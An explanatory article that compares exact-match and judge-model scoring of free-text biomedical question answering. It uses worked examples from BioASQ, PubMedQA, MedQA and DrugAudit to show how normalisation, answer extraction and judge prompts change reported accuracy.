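# Exact-match and judge-model scoring of free-text biomedical answers

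## Two ways to score the same answer

Biomedical question answering is the task of answering questions about medicine and the life sciences by computer, such as which gene causes a disorder, whether a drug lowers a risk, or what diagnosis fits a patient's symptoms. Researchers test a language model on this task with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions stored with their correct answers, and report the percentage the model gets right. Marking is trivial if the model only picks a letter, but if it writes a phrase or a paragraph, the marker has to decide whether that text agrees with the stored answer. Two common ways to automate this are to have a short program compare the two strings of characters or to have a second language model compare their meanings.

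Take the question "Which virus is best known as the cause of infectious mononucleosis?", which comes from a benchmark called BioASQ. Suppose the stored answer is "Epstein-Barr virus" and three models respond like this:

| Model's answer | Truth | Comparing strings | Comparing meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein-Barr virus | correct | 1 | 1 |
| Human herpesvirus 4 | correct | 0 | 1 |
| Infectious mononucleosis is caused by cytomegalovirus, a herpesvirus that spreads through saliva. | wrong | 0 | 0 |

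Comparing strings gives a score of 1 out of 3, while comparing meanings gives 2 out of 3, which is the correct score here. The scores differ because the second answer, human herpesvirus 4, is another name for the same virus, but the two names have no words in common.

The third answer is wrong, but a weak second model might well pass it, because cytomegalovirus is a herpesvirus, spreads through saliva and can cause a similar illness. The score would then be 3 out of 3 although no answer had improved. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports a similar error that the second model caught. A small open model attributed a genetic condition to the gene GNAS, while the stored answer named EXT1 and EXT2. The small model's response shared more wording with the stored answer than did the response of GPT-4.1-nano, which named the right genes. But the second model gave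 the small model's response an average of 0.00, against 0.92 for GPT-4.1-nano.

### Definitions

The reference answer, which many papers call the gold answer, is the answer stored in the dataset as correct. Exact match gives a score of 1 if the model's answer, after a stated normalisation, is the same string as a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. Normalisation deals with details such as capital letters and punctuation. Exact-match accuracy is the average of these scores.

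A judge model is a language model prompted to decide whether an answer agrees with the reference answer. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues (2026) give their judge models a French medical question, its reference answer and a generated answer, and ask them to return only 1 if the two answers are equivalent or 0 if they are not. Judge accuracy is the share of answers that the judge model accepts. The name can mislead, because judge accuracy measures the performance of the model under test, not how often the judge model is right. Belmadani and colleagues use "accuracy" to mean the share of the judge model's verdicts that match a physician's.

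A judge model, as defined here, always receives the reference answer. Some methods called "LLM-as-a-judge" omit it, and this makes a large difference. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek v3 grade answers to hard mathematics problems. They measured its agreement with a rule-based checker using Scott's π, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. DeepSeek v3 scored 0.72 without the reference answer and 0.98 with it. Checking whether two answers match is usually easier than working out whether one answer is true.

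The gap is judge accuracy minus exact-match accuracy on the same set of answers. For *n* answers, write *E*ᵢ for the exact-match score of answer *i* and *J*ᵢ for the judge model's verdict on it:

gap = (1/*n*) Σ (*J*ᵢ − *E*ᵢ) = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

Here *b* is the number of answers that only the judge model accepts, and *c* is the number that only exact match accepts. Answers cancel out when the two methods agree on them. In the mononucleosis example, *b* is 1, *c* is 0 and *n* is 3, so the gap is 33 percentage points.

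*c* should be small because a judge model is unlikely to reject an answer that is identical to the reference, but *b* can be very large. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) found that string comparison often rejects answers that people consider correct and rarely accepts ones they consider wrong. A match is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but a failed match is only weak evidence that it is wrong. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) relies on this asymmetry, using exact matches to find sets of answers likely to contain correct ones, but not to decide which answers were correct.

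The formula subtracts one score from the other for each answer, so the gap is defined only when both methods score the same stored text, produced by one model from one prompt. Rerunning the model for the second metric does not work if the wording of its answers changes. Comparing an exact-match figure from one publication with a judge figure from another is worse, because the difference also includes the effects of anything else the two research groups did differently.

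### From copied spans to written sentences

Exact match became standard at a time when systems mostly did not generate their own text. In *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built a set of 107,785 questions on Wikipedia passages in which every answer is a span, a piece of text copied from the passage. They listed ease of evaluation among the benefits of spans over free-form answers. When they scored one crowdworker's answer against the other workers' answers, people reached only 77.0% on exact match, even though they were all copying from the same paragraph. Most of the failures came from inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough".

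Chandak and colleagues explain that comparing strings works when a question has only one correct answer, but fails when that answer has too many paraphrases to list in full. Early medical benchmarks avoided this problem by making the model choose from a short list. In a blog post, Qiao Jin, the first author of one of these benchmarks, calls such tasks closed-ended and notes that scoring them requires no clinical experts. Jin considers open-ended tasks closer to real practice, but says progress on them is slow because they lack scoring methods that are both scalable and reliable.

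Then general-purpose language models arrived, and they answer in sentences. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) collected twelve systems' answers to 301 general-knowledge questions and scored each answer by exact match, by a judge model and by hand. DPR, in the table below, is an older system that finds a Wikipedia passage and copies a span out of it. InstructGPT is an early OpenAI model that writes its own answers, and it also served as the judge model.

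| System | Exact match (%) | Judge accuracy (%) | Human graders (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 45.9 | 55.1 | 58.8 | 9.2 |
| InstructGPT, question only | 12.6 | 77.1 | 71.4 | 64.5 |
| InstructGPT, with 64 example answers in the prompt | 33.9 | 67.8 | 75.8 | 33.9 |

The copying system scores 33 points higher than InstructGPT by exact match when InstructGPT is given only the question, but almost 13 points lower by human grading. Exact match therefore puts the two systems in the wrong order. The judge model ranked them correctly, but it missed many errors. Human graders rejected 86 of InstructGPT's answers to the bare questions, and the judge model accepted 30 of those, mostly long statements with invented detail. GPT-4, a stronger judge model, accepted only 9. Both judge models are old, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of a judge model in 2026. The risk that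 a judge model will miss an error in a long answer is more likely to last.

Biomedical answers are especially hard to score because many are names and codes. *CaresAI at BioCreative IX Track 1* (Abdel-Salam, Adewunmi and Abayomi, 2025) describes a model trained for a contest on questions about diseases, genes and chemicals. One type of question asked for the chromosome that carries a gene. When the reference answer was "Chromosome 2", the model would write "2", "Chr.2", "2 chromosome" or "Chromosome 2p13". The last answer scores 0 even though it is more precise than the reference answer.

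### What PubMedQA, MedQA and BioASQ store as correct

The choice of scoring method depends on what a dataset provides to compare answers against, and three widely used biomedical datasets provide quite different material.

PubMedQA contains research questions that scientists used as article titles. Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019) had two medical students label 1,000 of them yes, no or maybe, and set aside 500 as the test set. Another 61,200 unlabelled and 211,300 automatically generated questions are for training. In the labelled set, 55.2% of the answers are yes, 33.8% no and 11.0% maybe, so a system that always answers yes scores 55.2%. One question is whether giving statins before coronary bypass surgery reduces atrial fibrillation afterwards. The model receives the article's abstract without its conclusion. The label is "yes", and the dataset also stores the missing conclusion as a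 "long answer", which says that statin therapy before the operation seems to reduce the arrhythmia.

Each PubMedQA item has two possible reference answers, a one-word label and a written conclusion that averages 43 words. The researchers considered having systems write the conclusion but decided against it because writing styles vary too much. Their baseline was a classifier that could output only one of the three labels, so there was no free text to match. When a language model replies with a paragraph, scorers must first extract the label from it, a step the dataset was not built for.

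MedQA consists of questions from medical licensing exams. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, collected 12,723 in English, 34,251 in simplified Chinese and 14,123 in traditional Chinese. The English test set has 1,273 questions. Each question has four options, one of them correct. A typical question describes a 27-year-old man with pain on urination after unprotected sex on holiday, white cells in his urine and a negative culture, and asks which of the following is the most likely cause. The options are *Chlamydia trachomatis* (correct), systemic lupus erythematosus, *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* and *Treponema pallidum*.

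The MedQA paper describes the dataset as "free-form multiple-choice", which can mislead because the model chooses from listed options and is usually scored by comparing one letter with another. A researcher who removes the options can use the text of the right one as a reference answer. Exact match can fail on these references, even though English options average only 3.5 tokens (roughly, words or punctuation marks). The longest has 45 tokens, and two people are very unlikely to word an answer that long identically. Even in the short example, a model that writes "chlamydial urethritis" has made the diagnosis but fails exact match.

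BioASQ is a yearly contest, running since 2012, for which biomedical experts write questions out of their own work. Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of BioASQ 2026*, count 6,009 questions, of which 280 are this year's test set. Krithara, Nentidis and colleagues (2023), in *BioASQ-QA*, describe the four types:

- Yes/no questions (1,606), for example whether CpG islands, a kind of DNA region, occur at the sites where transcription starts.
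- Factoid questions (1,766), which have one entity as their answer. The mononucleosis question is one.
- List questions (1,201), such as "Which are the Raf kinase inhibitors?"
- Summary questions (1,436), which only a short text can answer, for example how the drug dabigatran affects a certain clotting test.

For the first three types, the expert stores what BioASQ calls an "exact answer": yes or no, a name, or a list of names. Despite its name, this reference answer doesn't have to be scored by exact match. The expert also adds synonyms as far as possible, so the entry for one enzyme holds both "CaM kinase II" and "CAMK2". A set of accepted names is called an alias list, and "Human herpesvirus 4" would be accepted if the expert had included it. Every question also has an "ideal answer", a paragraph, which the experts grade by hand on scales from 1 to 5. Summary questions have only the paragraph,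 so comparing strings is possible for only 4,573 of the 6,009 questions.

### Changes of metric, format and prompt

Published accuracy figures for the same model and dataset can differ because the metric, the question format or the prompt changed. Changing the metric means scoring the same stored answers in another way. Changing the format alters the question itself, usually by removing the answer options, and the resulting change in accuracy is called a format effect. Changing the prompt rewords the instructions but keeps the question and its options.

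Format is the easiest to confuse with metric, because the two tend to change together. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) ran twelve models on 2,576 questions from MedQA and two similar exam collections, first with the options and then without. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. A program compared letters in the first condition, and a judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, marked free text in the second. But the models also produced different answers in the two conditions, so the 31-point fall is not a gap between two scores of the same answers, and it doesn't show that judge models are harsh. It also has the opposite sign to the gaps in the InstructGPT comparison.

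Most of the fall is probably a real format effect. In a check by Nananukul and Kejriwal, an independent expert agreed with 49 of 50 verdicts from the judge model, a small sample but one that doesn't suggest massive error. Chandak and colleagues also found direct evidence that options reveal a lot about the answer. They trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question, and it was right 41% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a general benchmark where most questions have ten options. But some of the fall may be an artefact of removing the options. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) points out that the original answer may then no longer be the only correct one. A "which of the following" question with one right answer among four options may have several without them, and a judge model that follows the reference answer strictly will reject the others.

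PubMedQA is the exception that helps separate the effect of answer format from that of the scoring metric. Hiding its options changes nothing of substance, since the model still has to answer yes, no or maybe, so Nananukul and Kejriwal left it out of their comparison. For other datasets, ordinary practice mixes the two effects. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, includes PubHealthBench, whose multiple-choice version is scored by the accuracy of the chosen option and whose free-text version is scored by a judge model. The difference between those scores therefore reflects both format and metric.

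The effect of a prompt depends on the metric. The InstructGPT rows in the table above differ only in the prompt, and one version contained 64 example questions with their short answers. The examples nearly tripled the model's accuracy under exact match, lowered it by 9 points under the judge model, and raised it by 4 points under human grading. Presumably they mainly taught the model to be brief. The examples also cut the gap by almost half, so its size depends on the prompt as much as on the model or dataset.

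Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested this more systematically, with twelve rewordings of the instructions for each benchmark. On a set of school science questions scored by fixed rules, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the wording. The standard deviation was 0.28, compared with 0.005 when a judge model did the scoring. They conclude that much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts is an artefact of rigid scoring. The fixed rules for the science questions used the probabilities the model assigned to each option, not its written answer, so these figures do not quite compare two ways of scoring the same answer. The mathematics results come closer. The rules there simplified each expression before comparing it with the reference answer, and accuracy was about as stable across prompts as it was with the judge model.

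## What exact match counts as the same answer

Comparing two strings is the easy part of exact match. The steps before the comparison determine which strings the program compares, and they can move the score by tens of points. The full procedure is:

1. Extract the short answer from the model's response. From "Answer: the Epstein-Barr virus." this step keeps "the Epstein-Barr virus."
2. Normalise that answer and every reference string by the same rules.
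3. Compare the answer with each reference string, giving 1 if the two are identical and 0 if they are not.
4. Take the maximum, so that one match is enough.
5. Average over all the questions.

Write *a*ᵢ for the response to question *i*, *R*ᵢ for its set of reference strings, *x* for extraction and *N* for normalisation. Let same(*s*, *t*) be 1 if two strings are identical and 0 otherwise. Then

*E*ᵢ = max over *r* in *R*ᵢ of same(*N*(*x*(*a*ᵢ)), *N*(*r*))

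exact-match accuracy = (1/*n*) Σ *E*ᵢ

The official SQuAD script, available on Hugging Face, does steps 2 to 5 in under a hundred lines of Python. It normalises text by lowercasing it, deleting punctuation, deleting the words "a", "an" and "the", and collapsing repeated spaces, in that order. It has no extraction step because SQuAD systems output only a copied span.

### Five ways to compare

Papers use "exact match" loosely, and some report a different string metric under a similar name. Five are common:

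- Raw string equality skips normalisation, so a capital letter or a final full stop is enough to fail an answer.
- SQuAD-style exact match normalises both strings first.
- Alias-list match does the same but accepts any name on a list.
- Substring match, often called "contains", accepts a response if a reference string occurs anywhere inside it.
- Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If *P* is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, and *R* the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, then F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

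The table applies all five metrics to the mononucleosis question, where the reference answer is "Epstein-Barr virus". The alias list adds "Human herpesvirus 4", and the other metrics use only the reference answer. Substring match and token F1 use SQuAD normalisation, and no step extracts a short answer before scoring.

| Model's answer | Truth | Raw equality | SQuAD-style | Alias list | Substring | Token F1 |
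|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Epstein-Barr virus. | correct | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Human herpesvirus 4 | correct | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |
| It is caused by Epstein-Barr virus. | correct | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Epstein Barr virus | correct | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Cytomegalovirus, not Epstein-Barr virus | wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Zika virus | wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The third answer scores 0, 1 or 0.5 depending on the metric. Half the words in the wrong answer "Zika virus" match, so token F1 gives it the same score as a correct sentence and a higher score than the right virus written without its hyphen. Substring match accepts the correct sentence, but also accepts an answer that explicitly rules the virus out.

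The choice matters just as much on real answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had people mark nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions and scored the same answers with string metrics. The prompt asked for an answer in a few words. The chat version of Llama-2 13B got 0.25% (one answer out of 400) by exact match, 46.25% by substring match and 56.5% from the human markers.

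Normalisation can differ even within one study. Thakur and colleagues report that the base version of Mistral 7B scored 59.50% by exact match and 57.25% by substring match. Under the same normalisation, substring match can never score below exact match, because a string that equals a reference also contains it. Presumably the two programs normalised the strings differently, although the paper describes both only as case-insensitive.

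### Names, doses and signs

SQuAD's rules suit questions about Wikipedia pages, where "the" or a comma rarely affects an answer's meaning. In biomedicine, a single letter can identify a virus and a full stop can mark the decimal point in a dose. Ali, Strachan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Biomedical Reranking for LLM-Based Question Answering over Longitudinal Clinical Notes*, used a more conservative normaliser on questions about hospital patients. It lowercases the text, keeps articles, full stops, percent signs, plus signs, hyphens and slashes, and replaces other symbols with spaces.

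The next table shows the results of applying both sets of rules by hand. IL-2 is an immune signalling protein, and HER2 is a protein whose status guides breast cancer treatment. A 1 means the two strings match.

| Reference answer | Model's answer | Same meaning? | SQuAD rules | Rules that keep signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acetaminophen | paracetamol | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Chromosome 2 | Chr.2 | yes | 0 | 0 |
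| Epstein-Barr virus | Epstein Barr virus | yes | 0 | 0 |
| IL-2 | IL2 | yes | 1 | 0 |
| warfarin | Warfarin. | yes | 1 | 0 |
| hepatitis A | hepatitis | no | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 mg | 15 mg | no | 1 | 0 |
| HER2+ | HER2- | no | 1 | 0 |
| p < 0.05 | p > 0.05 | no | 1 | 1 |

The SQuAD script turns "hepatitis A" into "hepatitis" because it lowercases the text and then removes the "a" as an article. It turns "1.5 mg" into "15 mg", so a tenfold overdose counts as correct. Keeping the signs removes three of the four false acceptances but creates two new false rejections, one of them caused only by a final full stop. The last row fails under both sets of rules because neither keeps the "less than" and "greater than" signs.

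VisualQA's *Results Format Overview*, which sets the rules for a benchmark of questions about images, removes full stops except in decimals, so "1.5 mg" is unchanged. It replaces hyphens with spaces, so "Epstein Barr virus" would match "Epstein-Barr virus", but "IL2" would no longer match "IL-2". No fixed treatment of the hyphen gets both names right. The rules also delete articles, so "hepatitis A" still loses its "A".

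The SQuAD script fails more oddly when reused for exam questions with lettered options. The reference answer "A" normalises to an empty string, as does a blank response, so the script marks a blank response correct whenever the right option is A. A simple precaution is to normalise all the reference answers in a dataset and check whether any become empty or whether different answers become identical.

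This kind of false acceptance happens only when the model writes the particular wrong string that the clean-up merges with the right one, whereas a correct answer can be rejected just for being worded differently. Cleaning up punctuation will not make "paracetamol" match "acetaminophen", the American name for the same drug. That takes an alias list, such as the synonyms supplied with MedHopQA, the dataset behind the "Chr.2" example. Adding a name can never lower a score, but the list only covers names that somebody thought of. It can also let errors in. For example, one of the trivia lists that Thakur and colleagues print accepts "Peter Balke" for the artist Peter Blake.

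Ali and colleagues tested a system on the hospital questions. With its best retrieval method, it scored 8.0% by exact match, even with the cautious normaliser, and 48.6% by a judge model on the same 1,000 answers. Exact match was 14.2% on the closed-ended questions, where the prompt normally limited answers to 20 words, and 1.8% on the open-ended ones, where it asked for one to three sentences. The judge was the same model that wrote the answers, so 48.6% may be too high. Still, the 1.8% exact-match score is very weak evidence of how many open-ended answers were right.

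Substring matching also produces false matches in biomedical text. The string "no" occurs inside "known", "diagnosis" and "carcinoma", so a program that looks for it will find a negative answer in almost any paragraph about cancer. "Chromosome 1" occurs inside "chromosome 17", and "symptomatic" inside "asymptomatic". Matching only whole words fixes all of these, but "no doubt" still matches "no", and "not Epstein-Barr virus" still matches "Epstein-Barr virus".

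### Pulling the answer out of a long response

Most current models write some reasoning before they answer, so exact-match scoring now depends heavily on the step that extracts the answer. This step typically uses a set of search patterns, such as "take whatever follows 'the answer is'". It can fail because the response stops before it reaches an answer, because no pattern covers the form of the answer, or because a pattern picks up the wrong text.

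Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured the effect of cutting off responses on 1,319 school mathematics problems. In two runs that differed only in the token limit, the model Qwen3-8B scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens per response, which cut off every response, and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024.

Verma then scored one fixed set of responses to the same problems with three extractors. Taking the last number in the response gave 90.37%. Taking the number after a required marker gave 87.87%, partly because some responses continued past the marker to a later final value. A looser rule, which looked for phrases such as "answer is" or for an equals sign, gave 54.59% because it often picked up intermediate arithmetic. A looser rule therefore doesn't necessarily produce a higher score. These are mathematics answers, but a 36-point spread on identical text is a warning for any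 benchmark that relies on extraction.

Answers are harder to extract from wordier responses. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, checked pattern-based extraction against human readers on multiple-choice questions. They found that a prompt that constrains the format makes the answer easier to extract, but a model reasons better when it can write freely. Using a language model as the extractor still left some errors. They tested only models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones probably follow a format better.

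Letters in medical terms can be mistaken for answer choices. *ABCD* (2026) describes how the standard code for MMLU-Pro takes the last standalone capital letter from A to J when a response lacks the usual phrase. If a response ended with "consistent with hepatitis B" or "a deficiency of vitamin D", that rule would record B or D as the answer. Yes/no questions have a similar problem because a rationale can easily contain both words. *SEPAL* (2026) describes an extractor that prioritizes an explicit final answer near the end of the response, with tests to check that it ignores an ordinary "yes" or "no" in the rationale.

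When no pattern finds an answer in a response, the program usually records a 0. The reported accuracy is therefore *p* × *q*, where *p* is the share of responses with a readable answer and *q* is the accuracy on those responses. A model that gets 80% of its readable responses right, but has readable answers in only 75% of responses, scores 60%. This score mixes medical accuracy with *p*, which measures whether the model followed the formatting instructions and varies between models. In *ABCD*, the main pattern worked on over 95% of responses for most models but on only about 70–80% for two DeepSeek models. Leaving out the unreadable responses can overstate a model's accuracy, because the model may be more likely to ramble or run out of space on the hardest questions.

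*Overview of the ClinIQLink 2025 Shared Task on Medical Question-Answering* (Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman, 2025) reports an extreme medical case. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 0.775 on multiple-choice questions and 0.790 on true/false questions, but Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a version trained to reason at length, scored 0.000 on both. It buried its answers in long chains of reasoning with an ambiguous or missing final line, and all 813 of its true/false responses were invalid. The organisers attribute the zeros to poor compliance with the task rather than a lack of comprehension. They are surely right, since random guessing would answer about half the true/false questions correctly.

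The problem persists with stronger models. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a contest on linguistics puzzles, found that lightly cleaning up the answers raised the score of one Claude Opus run from 61.0 to 75.1 and that of a GLM-5.2 run from 30.5 to 45.0. Scores didn't change for runs that were already well formatted.

One remedy is to use a language model only to extract answers. *MedVision* (2025), a benchmark of measurements on medical images, passes each response that its fixed rules can't read to a second model, which finds the stated answer. On one task this raised the share of readable responses from 79.0% to 93.9%. Fixed rules still do the scoring, so the second model is not a judge model in the sense used here.

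### The case for exact match

People still use exact match, although it can fail in many ways, partly because a string comparison costs almost nothing. That reason is weaker than it used to be, since judge models aren't expensive either. Thakur and colleagues list about 30 GPU-hours and $8 in fees for their main evaluations, which covered nine models' answers and eleven judge models.

A better reason to use exact match is that it is repeatable. The same stored responses and the same script give the same score on any computer in any year, but a company can update or withdraw a judge model that it hosts. Anyone can also trace a rejected answer to the characters that caused the mismatch. *When the Ruler is Broken* (2026) reports a small test on 50 computer security logs in which a mismatched field name held a model's accuracy at 0%, and a more tolerant parser raised it to 76% on the same outputs.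 The fault was severe, but it had a single cause that a programmer could find and fix without running the model again, whereas a judge model's mistakes rarely share one cause.

Exact match also gives no credit for a confident tone or for accurate background around a wrong gene. When Thakur and colleagues submitted only "Yes" or "Sure" as the answer to every trivia question, some judge models, notably Llama-2 70B, accepted a significant number of these answers. Some judges even rejected answers copied verbatim from the reference list. A string comparison cannot make either mistake. These judges were models from 2023 and 2024, and the best judges of the time did much better.

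A metric can rank models correctly even when its scores are wrong. Thakur and colleagues compared each metric's ranking of the nine models with the human ranking, using a correlation that equals 1 when the orders are identical. Substring match reached 0.99, about the same as GPT-4 Turbo as a judge (0.98), although it scored most of the models more than 10 points too low. Exact match reached only 0.67, because it penalised the chat models far more than the others for their wordiness. The models were fairly easy to rank because their human-assigned scores ranged from 56% to 91.5%, and models with closer scores would be harder to rank. The results suggest that a string metric is safest for comparing models that write answers of similar length and style.

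## What a judge model counts as the same answer

Judge-model scoring replaces string comparison with a plain-language instruction to a model. Whether an answer counts as correct then depends on how researchers word that instruction, what else they show the judge, and how they convert its replies into scores.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DrugClaw and DrugAudit*, describe one such procedure in full. DrugAudit is a set of 3,772 questions about drugs, with reference answers drawn from nine databases. The scoring works like this:

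1. A program fills in a template with the question, its type, the reference answer and the model's answer, and sends it to the judge with a fixed set of instructions.
2. The judge returns a verdict of Yes, Partial or No, with a one-sentence reason and the key facts that matched or were missing.
3. The program reads the verdict out of the reply.
4. It converts Yes to 1, Partial to ½ and No to 0.
5. It averages these numbers over all the answers.

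With a judge that can only accept or reject, step 4 produces only ones and zeros, and the average is judge accuracy.

Step 3 can fail, just as answer extraction can. Wang and colleagues tested two versions of their own system, DrugClaw. DrugClaw-graph writes long answers that combine many claims, and the judge, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, gave no readable verdict on 47% of them. With those answers left out, DrugClaw-graph has a judge score of 0.685, far above the 0.461 of the best competing system, DeepEvidence. Wang and colleagues also recalculated a composite index, 40% of which is the judge score, with every unreadable verdict counted as No. The recalculated index implies that the judge score falls to about 0.37 for DrugClaw-graph and from 0.656 to about 0.46 for DrugClaw-linear, which writes shorter answers, so the lead over DeepEvidence disappears. Counting unreadable verdicts as No is too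 harsh, since they carry no information about the answer, but a score that omits nearly half the answers is hard to interpret. Running the judge again would be better.

Some researchers call the judge only when exact match fails, as Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) do in *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents*. This reduces the number of judge calls and makes *c* in the formula for the gap 0, because matching strings never go to the judge, which might have rejected them. It also keeps exact match's false acceptances, such as "15 mg" for "1.5 mg".

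Some papers take a majority vote over several verdicts on each answer. *Teach-to-Reason* (2026) runs one judge five times, while *SciEGQA* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses five different models. Repeating one judge reduces random variation but keeps any consistent bias. Using different models can reduce that bias too, provided they don't all share it.

### Agreement with the reference and medical correctness

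Researchers can ask a judge "does this answer agree with the reference?" or "is this answer medically correct?" The two questions have the same answer as long as the reference is right and complete. They come apart when it is not:

| Question | Reference answer | Model's answer | Agrees with the reference? | Medically correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many chromosomes does a normal human body cell have? | 48 | 46 | no | yes |
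| How many chromosomes does a normal human body cell have? | 48 | 48 | yes | no |
| Inherited mutations in which gene raise the risk of breast cancer? | BRCA1 | BRCA2 | no | yes |

Textbooks gave the number of chromosomes as 48 until the 1950s, so that reference is out of date. The breast cancer reference is correct but incomplete, because mutations in either gene raise the risk.

DrugAudit has a subtler version of this problem. Some of its reference answers are "no data", and a model that declines to answer those questions for lack of data gets a Yes. But if the database has no record of a drug's effect and a published paper does, a model that correctly gives the paper's figure could get a No. The judge is instructed to reject answers containing invented facts that the reference doesn't support, and it can't check whether the figure is real. DrugClaw presumably benefits from searching the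 same databases that supplied the references. Among refusals with a readable verdict, 91% of DrugClaw-linear's got a Yes because the reference was also "no data", compared with 1 to 5% for the competing systems.

A judge model asked whether an answer matches the reference may also judge it on other grounds. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told judge models to mark against the new references. A judge following these instructions would accept answers that matched the new reference and reject those that matched the old one. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's verdicts were right 98.5% of the time with the original references and 49.8% with the swapped ones. Half of the answers should have been accepted, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 50%. The judges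 erred mainly by rejecting answers that matched the new reference.

Random replacements can be absurd, while real dataset errors are usually more believable. With plausible wrong references, GPT-4o scored 77.1%. GPT-5 did much better, falling only from 97.6% to 95.3% even with random replacements. Lee and colleagues found that more detailed instructions and worked examples did not solve the problem. They attribute the large falls on science questions to stable facts that models have learned well. If so, a judge like GPT-4o would tend to reject a reference of 48 chromosomes but accept a wrong reference about an obscure enzyme. Its score would then combine agreement with the reference and correctness in unknown proportions.

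One solution is to record agreement with the reference and factual errors separately. For a set of exam questions called CareQA, *Medmarks* has the judge treat the reference as correct but often incomplete. The judge records whether the answer matches the reference's main claim, and whether it contains anything clearly false according to the reference or standard medical knowledge.

Another option is to show the judge the source material. The judge in *Teach-to-Reason* receives a radiology report and relies mainly on it, and uses the reference answer to identify what the question requires. In *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), the judge receives the patient's discharge summaries and uses the reference only as guidance. A wrong reference affects scores less in these designs, but the judge has to interpret a medical record, which is harder than comparing two short answers.

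### Decisions that prompts leave open

Even a judge that follows the reference needs rules for near matches. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, use a strict prompt to score a model's free-text diagnoses for cases based on MedQA. The judge receives only the model's diagnosis and the reference diagnosis, without the patient's case, and returns 1 or 0. By contrast, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, give the judge no rules beyond a yes-or-no question about whether two answers about a medical image are "semantically equivalent".

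The table compares these prompts with those of DrugAudit and Wu and colleagues, whose questions are general knowledge.

| If the model's answer... | DrugAudit (Wang and colleagues) | MedQA cases (Li and colleagues) | General knowledge (Wu and colleagues) | Medical images (Byun and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is broader than the reference | Partial if it covers some of the facts | reject | no explicit rule | no rule |
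| is narrower than the reference | no explicit rule | accept | no explicit rule | no rule |
| adds correct facts | accept | no rule | accept if nothing conflicts | no rule |
| hedges, as in "probably warfarin" | no rule | no rule | no rule | no rule |
| lists several candidates | no rule | reject unless it commits to the right one | depends on whether the others conflict | no rule |
| uses other units or rounding | accept conversions and differences up to 5% | no rule | accept if "equal or very close" | no rule |

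When a prompt has no rule for what counts as the same answer, each judge model applies its own. Given Byun and colleagues' bare prompt, GPT-5 rejected answers such as "no disease" when the reference was "none", which the researchers considered too strict.

Wrong details alongside a right answer are another source of disagreement. For general-knowledge questions, Li and colleagues tell the judge to ignore extra details that don't answer the question, even inaccurate ones. Yu and colleagues tell their judges to reject any response that introduces a substantive error. An answer that names the right gene but misstates how the disease is inherited would pass under the first instruction and probably fail under the second.

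Doctors commonly write a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. A single verdict suits such a list badly, so *DDX-TRACE* (2026) has the judge label each diagnosis as exact, acceptable or unmatched, and score it from 0 to 3 on a rubric written for that case.

DrugAudit has the most detailed rules on numbers. If the reference is 5.3 µM, the judge marks "5300 nM" as a Yes because it is the same concentration in different units. DrugAudit also allows a 5% tolerance on continuous values, so the judge would accept anything from about 5.04 to 5.57 µM. That tolerance is reasonable for laboratory measurements of drugs, but applying it to other quantities would be dangerous. For a normal blood pH of 7.40, it would accept values from 7.03 to 7.77, a range that is life-threatening at both ends.

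The DrugAudit prompt is also ambiguous just outside the tolerance. It reserves No for a different value that the equivalence rules don't cover, but allows Partial for a minor inaccuracy that leaves the clinical conclusion unchanged. A value that is 8% off can fit both descriptions. The prompt in *MedLoCoMo* (2026), a benchmark of medical dialogues, gives the judge even more discretion by telling it to reject answers that are "incomplete enough to be wrong".

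### "Pneumonia" and "pneumococcal pneumonia"

Pneumococcal pneumonia is pneumonia caused by one particular bacterium, so one of these diagnoses contains the other. Applying two of the prompts by hand gives these scores:

| Reference answer | Model's answer | Strict binary prompt (Li and colleagues) | DrugAudit prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| pneumococcal pneumonia | pneumonia | 0 | ½ |
| pneumonia | pneumococcal pneumonia | 1 | 1 or 0 |

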